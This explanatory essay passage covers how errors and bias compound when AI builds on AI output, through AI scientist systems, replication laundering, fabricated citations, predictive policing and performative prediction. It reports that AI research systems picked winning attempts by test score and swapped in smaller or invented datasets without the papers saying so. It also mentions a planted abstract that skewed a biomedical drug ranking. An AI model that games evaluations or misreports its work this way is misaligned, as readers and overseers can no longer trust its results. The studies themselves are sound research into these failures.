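A small calculation, again only an illustration, shows why convergence isn't runaway growth either. Suppose each rewrite turns a true claim false with probability a and a false claim true with probability b. If x is the share of false claims, then

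next x = x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a,

and x settles at a/(a + b). With a at 2% and b at 8%, it settles at 20%. After 30 rounds, 19% of the claims are false if all of them started out true, and 23% if all of them started out false. With the two probabilities swapped, the share settles at 80%. The errors rise or fall towards a level that depends on the model's habits, and then stop.

Growth can feed on itself if a writer is more likely to repeat an error that is already common. Suppose each new article takes three articles at random from the previous round and adopts the version that most of them give. Then

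next x = 3x² − 2x³.

Whichever version starts in the majority takes over, whether or not it is true. A false version that starts in 75% of the articles rises to 84%, then 93%, then 99%, while one that starts in 25% falls to 16%, then 7%, then 1%.

The writers in the recirculation experiment did not follow the majority in this way. Three-quarters of the outside reports were false, but only 22 of 96 articles in the comparison group endorsed the false version, and 14 of 96 did when generated articles were recirculated. The writers still mentioned it, so a later system that counted the articles mentioning a claim, without checking whether they endorsed it, would find the false version in 92 of 96.

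## How could AI-run research build up false findings?

Models that rewrite each other's text can only keep, lose or distort what the text already contained. A research system also runs experiments, which can add new facts and expose old errors. But an experiment can also produce a false result, as the unfair test in the protein study did. Researchers have started to measure such mistakes within single studies by AI scientist systems. Claims about how the mistakes spread from one study to the next still rest mostly on argument.

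### Four faults inside a study

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from a task description to a finished paper without human help. They looked for four faults that human researchers also commit: choosing easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever measure looks best, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

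A system might do well on a familiar benchmark only because its language model had been trained on the data, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determines whether the right answer is accept or reject.

To study how the systems choose benchmarks, they made 20 versions of the task, from very easy to very hard, gave them random five-letter names and asked each system to pick four. The systems were not told how hard each version was, but in some runs they could see the best previous score on it. When The AI Scientist v2 could see these scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers. When it couldn't, 18% did, which is about what random choice would give. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In about 80% of the runs in which it made a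 choice, it took the first four versions on the list.

Only the preference for easy versions makes results look better than they should. Taking the first four datasets on a list is harmless if the order is random, as it was here. But if every study worked from the same published list, they would all neglect the same datasets.

To test for leaked data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that a method that didn't use leaked data could score no more than about 80% or 70%. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of 20 runs, scoring 71% when the limit was 70%. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs.

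Neither system had looked at the test labels. In the suspicious runs, they had used a smaller sample of the data or made up their own dataset, and the finished papers did not always mention it. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory made one such substitution to speed up training. This shortcut is sensible in a trial run, but it produces a false finding when the paper presents the score as a result on the full benchmark.

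To test how the systems choose a measure, the researchers defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure would fall further than the other. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure in three. The shape measure gave the higher score in those three runs, but three runs are too few to show a pattern, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, including some it had devised itself.

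### Picking the winner by its test score

The results on selection were much worse. Researchers are supposed to keep test data aside until the end, because a method chosen for its test score tends to have been lucky on that test. AI scientist systems make many attempts at a project and use an internal scoring step to choose which attempt to develop or report. In both systems, this step had access to the test scores.

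Luo and colleagues collected sets of five attempts in which the ones that did best in training and validation (the trial scores used during development) also did best on the test. They then reversed the test scores, giving the best attempt the worst score and the worst attempt the best, and changed nothing else. A scoring step that did not use the test scores would have made the same choices as before. The table shows how often each system picked each attempt, as a percentage of 200 choices.

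| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst attempt about half the time when that attempt had the best test score, but never otherwise.

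Reporting only the best score from many methods can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose a system tries ten methods, each correct 70% of the time, on a test with 1,000 items. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.4 points, so the best of the ten will score about 72.2% on average. With 100 methods, the best will average about 73.6%, and a paper that reports only that score will show a 3.6-point improvement that doesn't exist.

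The next study has to beat 73.6%. A method whose true accuracy is 72% will usually fall short, and the system may drop it in favour of one that scored higher by chance. So the inflated score can distort later studies even if none of them uses the method that produced it.

Both systems ran on models that are now old, and a newer model might disregard the test scores. Developers don't have to rely on that, because they can hide the scores from the selection step until the end. Selection by test score is therefore one of the easier faults to remove, at least within one project. It is harder to remove when hundreds of projects share a test set and each publishes its score.

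### What a reviewer can see

Luo and colleagues also measured how well a reviewer could find the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which ones did. The model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the finished paper, barely better than chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the system's logs and code. Accuracy rose most for leaked data, from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows where the test data went.

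The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, including the leaks, and altered the code and logs to match. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the 74% could be too high for real projects.

With the full records, the reviewer caught 78% of the faulty projects. In the simple model of inherited flaws, that catch rate would stop flaws from spreading if each study relied on no more than four earlier ones. But the reviewer also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of its flags would be correct, and someone would have to sort out the false ones. When it saw only the paper, it flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

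This is a problem for any system that builds its archive from finished papers, because the paper is the part of a project that later studies are most likely to draw on and the part where these faults are hardest to see.

### Errors that start with the question

All four faults concern how a system carries out a study, but an error can also enter earlier, when the system decides what to ask. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that conducted psychological research with human participants. The system belongs to Explore Science, an Australian company that employs some of the researchers. It produced three papers on visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. Each took about 17 hours of running time and $114 of computing, on top of about $4,500 for the 288 people who took part online. The researchers supplied the psychological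 tasks and launched the experiment by hand.

Data from the participants could contradict the system's hypotheses. The system recorded these hypotheses before it saw any data, and many of them failed. In one study, only two of five were supported, both only partially. All three papers mainly found that expected relationships were weak or absent, so the system was not limited to confirming its own expectations.

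Wehr and colleagues write, however, that mistakes in the original question or design persisted through several rounds of checking, that later steps tended to build on them, and that explicit error checks "only seldom" corrected them. They liken this to anchoring, the human habit of giving too much weight to whatever one hears first. They don't say how many mistakes they saw or how many survived, so we can't calculate what share was caught. Their account is still some evidence of the problem, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

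New data can refute a prediction without revealing that the question behind it was confused. Human experts who read the three papers found that one applied a theory of visual memory to tasks it was never meant for, an error that no participant's answer could have exposed. Another treated two perfectly correlated quantities as if they were separate.

The system's internal reviewers did catch other kinds of mistakes. When the researchers removed them from the analysis stage, one of three reruns failed completely and another was incomplete. The analyses also used much smaller samples and less suitable statistics. The reviewers seem to have been good at noticing broken analyses but not mistaken premises, which is worrying because later work is more likely to reuse premises than code.

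Wehr and colleagues checked reliability by running one study five more times with the same question and data. Every run reached the same broad conclusions, but agreement between runs with the same inputs shows only that random error in the analysis was small.

Like the later studies in the protein example, the three papers aren't independent. The system calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, but that study used data from the 277 people who had given usable answers in the first. A fault in the data collection would therefore affect all three papers.

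### The null result gap

Most projects begin with a search of the published literature, which is not a fair sample of what researchers have tried. Studies that find an effect are more likely to appear in print than studies that find nothing. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, a position paper, measures the resulting distortion with the *null result gap*:

Δ = (share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful) − (share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate).

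In psychology, a large project published in 2015 repeated 100 studies and found that about 36% replicated. Chauhan's paper supposes that the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, which would make the gap 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The paper also gives rough gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and warns that fields with well-documented replication problems don't represent all of science. The true gap in psychology may be smaller than 0.56, because a replication can fail by missing a real effect.

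Chauhan argues that an AI scientist system widens the gap in three steps. A search engine looks for papers that resemble the query, and a query about an effect resembles the papers that found it. The language model then turns mixed evidence into a tidy story. Finally, an automated reviewer prefers confident and novel claims. Chauhan gives each step a multiplier and takes the product as an "amplification index":

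1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18.

Chauhan chose these multipliers with related research in mind, without measuring them in a working system, and describes them as conservative. That research includes a finding that language models overstated the scope of scientific results in 26–73% of summaries. If the multiplier for every step were 1.1, the index would be 1.33. The paper also uses the same symbol for the index times the gap, which for psychology is 2.18 × 0.56 ≈ 1.22, so "the amplification index" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which quantity is meant.

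The formula can't show that amplification happens, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1. A search tool that looked for failed replications should have a multiplier below 1, which the formula doesn't allow. The 1.4 multiplier for retrieval is also based partly on evidence about which results get published, which is already included in the gap.

It's also unclear how an index of 2.18 would affect a reader's beliefs. One natural interpretation is that the index multiplies the odds of encountering a positive result. In a literature that is 92% positive, those odds are 11.5 to 1. Multiplying by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96%, so the gap rises from 0.56 to 0.60. The change is small because so little of the literature was negative to begin with. If the published evidence were evenly split, the same index would raise the positive share from 50% to 69%. On this reading,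 AI systems distort the evidence most on disputed questions, and most of the distortion in psychology predates them.

### From rediscovery to false confirmation

Chauhan's main example is *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control runs down with use, so someone who has just resisted a biscuit will give up sooner on a puzzle. Many experiments supported it, but in 2016 a large preregistered replication across many laboratories found little sign of the effect.

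Suppose someone asks an AI scientist system for ways to improve self-control, and its search returns the early experiments and reviews on ego depletion but not the failed replication. The system could write a sensible proposal for treatments based on ego depletion, with real citations, and an automated reviewer could give it a high score. Chauhan calls this *confident rediscovery*. The error comes entirely from what the search left out, since the system has invented nothing.

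A psychologist would probably recognise the problem at once, but it becomes harder to recognise if the proposal is later treated as evidence. Chauhan uses the term *replication laundering* for a loop in which one AI system makes a claim, another cites it as prior evidence, and the claim then reappears as a confirmation. To extend Chauhan's example, a second system might cite the proposal in a review of self-control treatments, and a third might cite both in a paper that describes ego depletion as "supported by recent work". The literature would then contain three new papers in favour of the effect, none of which had tested any new participants.

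Counting papers that repeat each other as separate evidence can cause a large error. Suppose a reader initially gives ego depletion a 10% chance of being real, and a supportive paper is three times as likely to appear if the effect is real as if it isn't. One such paper should raise the chance to 25%, and three independent ones should raise it to 75%. If two of the three only repeat the other, the chance should still be 25%, but a system that treats all three as independent will arrive at 75%.

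Several systems can produce the same illusion without citing each other in a circle. If they all read the same one-sided literature, they may separately reach the same false conclusion, and later papers can cite their agreement as evidence. Chauhan calls this *ghost evidence accumulation* and considers it the hardest failure to detect, because every paper may fairly represent what its system read.

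In principle, a reader can detect replication laundering by following the citations back to the original data and counting the experiments. Chauhan admits that the case for laundering is based on the structure of these systems, not on direct observation. A system like the one from Explore Science would also interrupt the loop whenever it recruited new people, because their answers don't depend on what earlier papers claimed.

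### What the scientific record already contains

Parts of this process are visible in published science. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records on the use of AI in writing and reviewing papers. Studies of large collections of papers have found changes in scientific prose since 2022 that point to the use of language models, and some have found obvious fragments of chatbot output in indexed articles. These studies establish that AI-generated text gets into the record, but they provide little evidence about false findings, since a biologist can ask a chatbot to polish a paragraph without changing the result.

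Invented references are a more direct sign of trouble. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported 100 made-up citations across 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It found more than 50 in papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026. The papers' authors could have looked up the references, and so could the NeurIPS reviewers. Wang and colleagues note that a false reference can come to look like an established source when later papers repeat it.

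The 17% in the title of İlter's *The 17% Gap* (2026) should not be quoted as the rate of invented references. İlter checked 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers on AI and reported in January that 17% were "phantoms", which the software could not match to any existing document. Of the 939 phantoms, 737 were probably real papers whose details were garbled when software extracted them from PDF files. Another 154 had identifiers that led nowhere, and İlter attributes at least 29 of those to the same extraction software cutting the identifier short. Only 48, or 0.9% of all the citations, matched almost nothing, and some of these may be real reports that the databases don't list. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

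The January version also predicts decay, using the same arithmetic as the simple model of inherited flaws when each artifact has one source and nobody checks anything. If each generation of papers spoils 17% of the good citations it inherits, half of them are gone after 3.7 generations. At 0.9%, it takes about 79. The prediction treats the share of bad citations found in existing papers as if it were the rate at which each generation adds new ones. İlter's own data show no sign of a decline. The phantom rate stayed flat over the 16 months of the study, though that is a short period.

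Later AI systems use the scientific record, whatever its quality. According to Wang and colleagues, the training data for the open language model OLMo included tens of millions of scholarly papers, and OpenScholar, a tool for summarising research, searches a large collection of them for each answer. Some systems also learn from judgements about papers. SPARK filters new research ideas with an evaluator trained on conference reviews. Another project trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict preferences based on citations, then used it to reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, for proposing ideas. If a false finding attracted many citations, this arrangement could reward ideas that resemble it.

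A correction can exist for years without affecting the AI systems that read the literature. Chauhan cites a study in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. In a separate study, three chatbots drew on 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells when they answered questions. These models are old, and a developer could fix much of this by checking each source against a public list of retractions.

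### Do AI errors compound worse than human ones?

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that AI-run research could build up false findings because it may lack the independent checks of human science. Human science corrects itself, in this account, because the people who produce results and those who check them are largely independent. They have different equipment, training and incentives, so their errors are mostly uncorrelated. In an automated pipeline, one underlying model may do both jobs, with the same blind spots in each. Once a flawed result enters the next model's training data, it also shapes the hypotheses that follow. Jeannot calls this "fundamentally worse" than the replication crisis, but offers no data for the comparison.

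Human science also builds up false findings. The laboratories that supported ego depletion had different staff and equipment, yet they produced a literature that a large replication failed to confirm. One well-known effort could reproduce only 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies. Human researchers share methods, career incentives and a preference for positive results, any of which can push many laboratories towards the same mistake. Researchers also keep citing retracted papers approvingly, and according to Chauhan, correcting an error takes from months to decades.

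A false claim can also become accepted when every laboratory works independently. Suppose many of them test an effect that doesn't exist, and 5% get a positive result by chance. If journals publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, the share of published results that are positive is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 34%.

If flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 20%, the share of published results that are positive rises to 71%, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the effect is real. Selective publication produces this misleading record even though nobody has copied anyone's error.

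AI systems could push this result in either direction. The selection by test score that Luo and colleagues found raises the false-positive rate, as flexible analysis does. But an AI system can write up a negative result for a few dollars, and Wehr and colleagues expect systems like theirs to produce many of them. If journals or archives published everything, a false-positive rate of 20% would leave only 20% of the published results positive, which is less misleading than the 34% from careful laboratories that hide most of their failures. So a rather sloppy system that reports every attempt could do less harm to the literature than a careful one that reports only its successes.

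The stronger part of Jeannot's argument concerns shared models. Language models make the same errors much more often than chance would predict, as described earlier, and a pipeline built on one model has no different model to check its work. Human science has nothing quite like this, since even close colleagues think separately. But no one has compared how correlated errors are in human laboratories and in AI pipelines working on the same research problems, so the size of the difference is unknown.

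Speed may matter more than correlation. At 17 hours per study, one copy of the Explore Science system could complete about 500 studies a year if it reused existing data. Suppose a false finding takes a year to correct. In that time, a human field might build one generation of papers on it, while an automated field could build hundreds. The error could therefore do much more damage before anyone corrects it, even if it grows no faster per generation.

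That would matter less if checking became faster at the same rate, but checking can require new participants, who are expensive. In Wehr and colleagues' experiment, the participants cost about 40 times as much as the computing for one paper, so writing another paper on old data is far cheaper than testing the old result on new people. Wang and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether published research could be reproduced. Human teams scored 94%, human teams with AI assistance 91%, and AI-led teams about 37%. Newer models may well do better, but on those figures, handing both the research and the checking to AI would have increased the output of papers while making the checks less reliable.

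Jeannot's conclusion is therefore plausible for a closed system that works quickly, uses one shared model and rarely collects new data, but it doesn't follow for AI research in general.

### Has anyone followed a false finding?

The direct test would be to follow a false finding from an AI-written paper through several generations of later AI-written papers. Wang and colleagues surveyed work up to 1 July 2026, with some later additions, and found that nobody had traced a complete case in which a particular AI-assisted paper or review entered a known collection, changed a named later system, and through that system altered a later paper, review or publication decision.

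Researchers have demonstrated some of the links separately. In one experiment, a single malicious abstract substantially changed how a biomedical database ranked drugs as treatments for diseases. But an attacker designed that abstract to have an effect, and an honest mistake might have much less influence. Wehr and colleagues saw errors persist from one stage to the next, but only within a single project. Shang and colleagues found signs that bad advice influenced later advice over five rounds, but the advice was about computer tasks, and the agents published no research.

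The protein panel's full path through the literature is hard to trace from ordinary records. Developers rarely publish a list of every document their models have learned from, and readers can't tell from a paper's references which sources shaped its argument. Someone tracing the panel would need to know which version of the archive each later system had read, and whether that system would have written a different paper if the panel had been missing.

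## How could AI-made policy advice reinforce its own bias?

When a government follows policy advice, it changes the world that supplies the next round of data. In the earlier example of a city planning its clinics, building where the records are fullest will produce even more records from those districts, so the next recommendation will look better supported than the last. By contrast, a false paper about a blood protein doesn't change the protein, so a later experiment can still expose the mistake.

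Sometimes a decision changes only what people observe. For example, a police patrol records the crime it comes across and misses crime elsewhere. A decision can also change the outcome itself, as when a bank charges a borrower more because it expects a default, and the higher payments cause one.

### Patrols and crime records

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records show 60 past incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Every day the police send their one patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol finds one incident. After 100 days the records show 160 incidents in the first district and still 40 in the second, because nobody has looked there, so the first seems to have 80% of the crime.

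A less extreme rule is to pick a district at random, with probability equal to its share of the records. The first district then has a 60% chance of gaining each new record, so its expected share stays at 60% and the bias, on average, neither grows nor shrinks.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this second rule as an urn of coloured balls. Drawing a ball sends the patrol to the district of that colour, and finding a crime adds another ball of the same colour. Although the two districts have equal crime rates, their shares do not reliably even out, and eventually settle at levels that depend on the starting counts and on luck. Starting from 60 and 40 balls, the first district typically ends up within about five points of 60%. Starting from 6 and 4, the first few patrols matter much more, and the second district has about a one-in-four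 chance of ending up with the larger share.

If the crime rates differ at all, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the district with more crime. In Ensign and colleagues' example, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other. The result is correct but doesn't cover how long the shift takes. If both districts start with 50 records, it typically takes more than a trillion records for the second district's share to reach 90%.

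Software shifts patrols much faster if it discards old records, which would otherwise slow the change. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted per day. Over 1,000 days, the system moved towards sending all patrols to the neighbourhood with more drug use, although it had only 57% of the two neighbourhoods' combined total.

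### What the Oakland records would have done

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's records of drug crime and compared the results with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. PredPol sold crime-prediction software to police forces. Arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

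In this first result, the software inherited a bias already in the records. To see whether the bias would grow, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those discoveries to its data. The algorithm then predicted, with increasing confidence, that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

The simulation is good evidence of what this algorithm does when extra policing uncovers extra crime. But the 20% figure was an assumption, and Oakland's police did not act on the forecasts. The comparison with the health survey also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the research group HRDAG.

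### Correcting the record

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to discount incidents from places that the police visit often. With patrols split 60 to 40, the system keeps an incident from the first district with a probability of 40% and one from the second with a probability of 60%. If each patrol finds one incident, the chance that a day adds a record to the first district is

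0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24,

and the chance for the second is 0.4 × 0.6, which is the same. New records now arrive evenly and gradually outweigh the old imbalance. After 900 of them, the first district's share is down to about 51%. The police could also keep every incident and give it a weight of one divided by the patrol share, which wastes less data.

When the researchers applied the correction to PredPol's input in 300 simulated years, its forecasts varied widely around the right split. But the correction needs some data from both districts. If the patrol always goes to the district with more records, the other district has no incidents to reweight, so the police would have to visit it occasionally to learn what is happening there.

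Crimes that residents report also help, because they don't depend on where the patrol went. If the two districts have equal crime and their residents report it at the same rate, giving these reports any weight eventually brings the record back to 50–50. When crime differs, some error remains, but with equal weight on reports and discoveries, it is small in two Oakland comparisons next to sending every patrol to one place. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest neighbourhood 60% of the patrols where 57% would be right in one comparison, and 66% where 61% would be right in the other.

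However, Lum and Isaac point out that reporting rates vary between communities because people who distrust the police may not call them. Reweighting also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they make arrests more readily in the first district, the corrected record will still contain that bias.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

The patrols changed the crime records but not the crime itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory that also covers predictions that change the outcome. In one of its examples, a bank charges high interest rates to borrowers it predicts are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

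Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of a risky group and 40% of a safer group would default if the forecasts had no effect. The bank sets its interest rates by the forecast, and each point the forecast is above 50% raises the true default rate by 0.2 points, while each point below lowers it by 0.2. The bank first forecasts 60% for the risky group, and 62% default. It retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 62%, and 62.4% default. The forecasts settle at 62.5% for the risky group and 37.5% for the safer one.

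At that point the forecasts match the outcomes exactly. An auditor who compared them would find a perfectly calibrated model, and retraining would change nothing, although the bank's own forecasts have added 2.5 points to the risky group's default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. In general, if D(θ) is the data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ measures the model's error, each round of retraining chooses

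θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(t)).

Whether this settles depends on three quantities. Let ε limit how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, let γ measure how sharply the error rises away from the best model, and let β limit how fast the slope of the error can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if

ε < γ/β,

retraining converges on a single stable model, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a factor of εβ/γ in every round. So a bias can grow for a few rounds and then stop, as the default rate did. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes later proofs that cover several institutions retraining at once, and systems whose mistakes cost them their users' trust, each under its own conditions.

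If the world reacts more strongly than this, the process may never settle. Suppose a navigation service predicts each morning that a road will be either jammed or clear, and drivers always act on the forecast. If it predicts a jam, everyone stays away and the road is clear. The retrained service then predicts a clear road, everyone takes it, and it jams, so the forecasts alternate forever and are always wrong.

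A model can settle down without reaching a good result. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the *performatively optimal* one, which has the smallest error on the data it brings about. In the bank example, their formula gives optimal forecasts of 66.7% and 33.3%. These forecasts aren't accurate, since only 63.3% of the risky group would then default. But their average squared error is lower than that of the stable forecasts because they push the two groups further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict.

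When the world reacts weakly to a model's predictions, the stable model is close to the optimal one, so retraining loses little accuracy. But this comparison measures only accuracy. A government that cared about harm to borrowers would have to include that harm in the objective, because neither retraining nor a better forecast would add it.

### Strong feedback

Perdomo and colleagues left open what happens when the reaction is strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still recover something useful if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, for example, watch time depends partly on a video's quality and partly on how prominently the site displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time.

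Let f* be the part that doesn't depend on the model, α its strength, and b the strength of the feedback. The next prediction is then

f(t+1) = (αf* + b f(t)) / (1 + δ),

where δ is a penalty on large predictions that the designer chooses. If α is 1 and b is 2, predictions without a penalty grow without limit, and any bias in the first one doubles every round. With δ at 4, they settle at a third of f*, and a bias in the first prediction shrinks by 60% every round. The predictions are too small, but they put the videos in the right order.

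This is encouraging for systems that get a steady supply of independent evidence. Reports from residents could provide it, but crime discovered by patrols doesn't, because a district without patrols produces no discoveries. Feedback also has to be equally strong everywhere for the districts to be ranked correctly. Suppose two districts have the same underlying need, with feedback of 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 and 5 times the true need. A penalty of 1 brings them much closer together, to 0.67 and 0.83 times the true need, but the second district still ranks higher.

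Hardt also shows how to use two rounds of retraining to measure the feedback. The bank's default forecasts for its risky group rose from 60% to 62% and then to 62.4%. The second increase is a fifth of the first, so the feedback is 0.2, and the bank can work backwards to the 60% default rate it would have seen without feedback. The method fails if other conditions change between rounds, because the effect of a recession in the second year, for example, would look like feedback.

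### What people learn from a biased system

Policy advice usually passes through a person who can reject it, but that person may not interrupt the loop, because in several experiments people adopted the AI system's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces, shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their responses answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

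Fifty new participants then worked alongside the network. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the network, and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for each group, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it.

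The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. After training on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. When the faces don't help predict the label, always giving the more common answer is the most accurate strategy, since it is right 53% of the time. In the same way, a model trained on officials' inconsistent decisions could turn a slight preference into a rule.

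Bias did not grow in this way among people who learned from other people. Participants changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with another person, compared with 33% of disagreements with the network. The label explained part of the difference, because participants who believed the network was a person still picked up its bias, but less of it.

Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but they followed it only from people to a network and back to people. They didn't train a second network on the answers of the people who had absorbed the bias. That network would have started from about 61% instead of 53%, and might well have ended up more biased than the first. However, people working alone tended to lose their initial bias after the first block of trials, and the researchers don't know how long the learned bias lasts.

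A second experiment suggests that people absorb only part of a bias. Participants estimated the percentage of dots moving right, alongside an algorithm that overstated it by about 25 points. Their own overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points within 30 trials. An accurate algorithm instead cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the measured influence of the two was the same.

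The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% showed white men. After seeing the pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

### Biased advice about hiring

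Hiring is closer to policy. An employer learns only how the people it hired turned out, so it doesn't find out when a rejection was a mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen applicants with simulated AI systems that had different degrees of racial bias. The applicants were equally qualified men, and the jobs ranged from systems analyst to housekeeper. With no AI or a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a biased system, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace advice.

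This effect is much stronger than the drift in the dot experiment, probably because the participants had the recommendation in front of them when they chose, whereas Glickman and Sharot measured what people thought before they saw the algorithm's answer. The immediate effect may be enough to create a feedback loop, because if an employer trains its next system on these choices, the data will contain the bias whether or not the recruiters came to believe in it.

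Telling people that advice comes from a machine might help protect them from its bias. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that this information had only a minimal effect on how people responded to statements about gender. The effect that did appear was that people agreed less with unbiased statements when they thought AI had written them, which the researchers interpreted as possible resistance. The study tested labels, not repeated exposure to biased advice, so it doesn't contradict the other experiments, but it suggests that a label alone would be a weak safeguard.

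Officials may also defer to AI advice for reasons that laboratory experiments leave out. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, argue from a review of earlier work that people under pressure in defence and the public sector may hand moral and legal responsibility to a system that appears objective. Lum and Isaac made a similar point about police chiefs, who once had to justify their own patrol decisions but could now refer to the software.

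### Language models as policy advisers

A language model learns about policy largely from what people write, and they write more about some problems than others. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four departed from the actual structure of European welfare spending in a similar way. The study attributes this to the models reflecting public debate, which gives far more attention to housing and youth unemployment than to contributory pensions and routine health care. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also changed their budgets little between the two countries.

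A budget that differs from the current one isn't necessarily worse, because a government may be spending too little on housing. The bigger problem is that a ministry that consulted all four could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Advice can also vary with the person who asks. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently changed models' answers about government benefits, law, politics, medicine and pay. For example, the models recommended lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white ones.

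An invented example shows how such differences could get into policy data. Suppose two equally large groups have the same need for a housing benefit, and a chatbot wrongly tells 10% of the first group and 30% of the second that they don't qualify. If those people give up and everyone else applies, the second group will make 22% fewer claims than the first. An adviser, human or AI, who treats claims as a measure of need would recommend spending less on the second group. Kearney and colleagues measured differences in the answers, not what people did afterwards, so the later steps are hypothetical.

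In hiring, biased advice from AI models could directly increase the use of biased models. *BiasLab* found that every model it tested leaned towards AI-assisted hiring, and warns employers not to rely on a model's own opinion when deciding whether to use AI in hiring. The study measured responses to written propositions, and a model might behave differently in a real hiring process.

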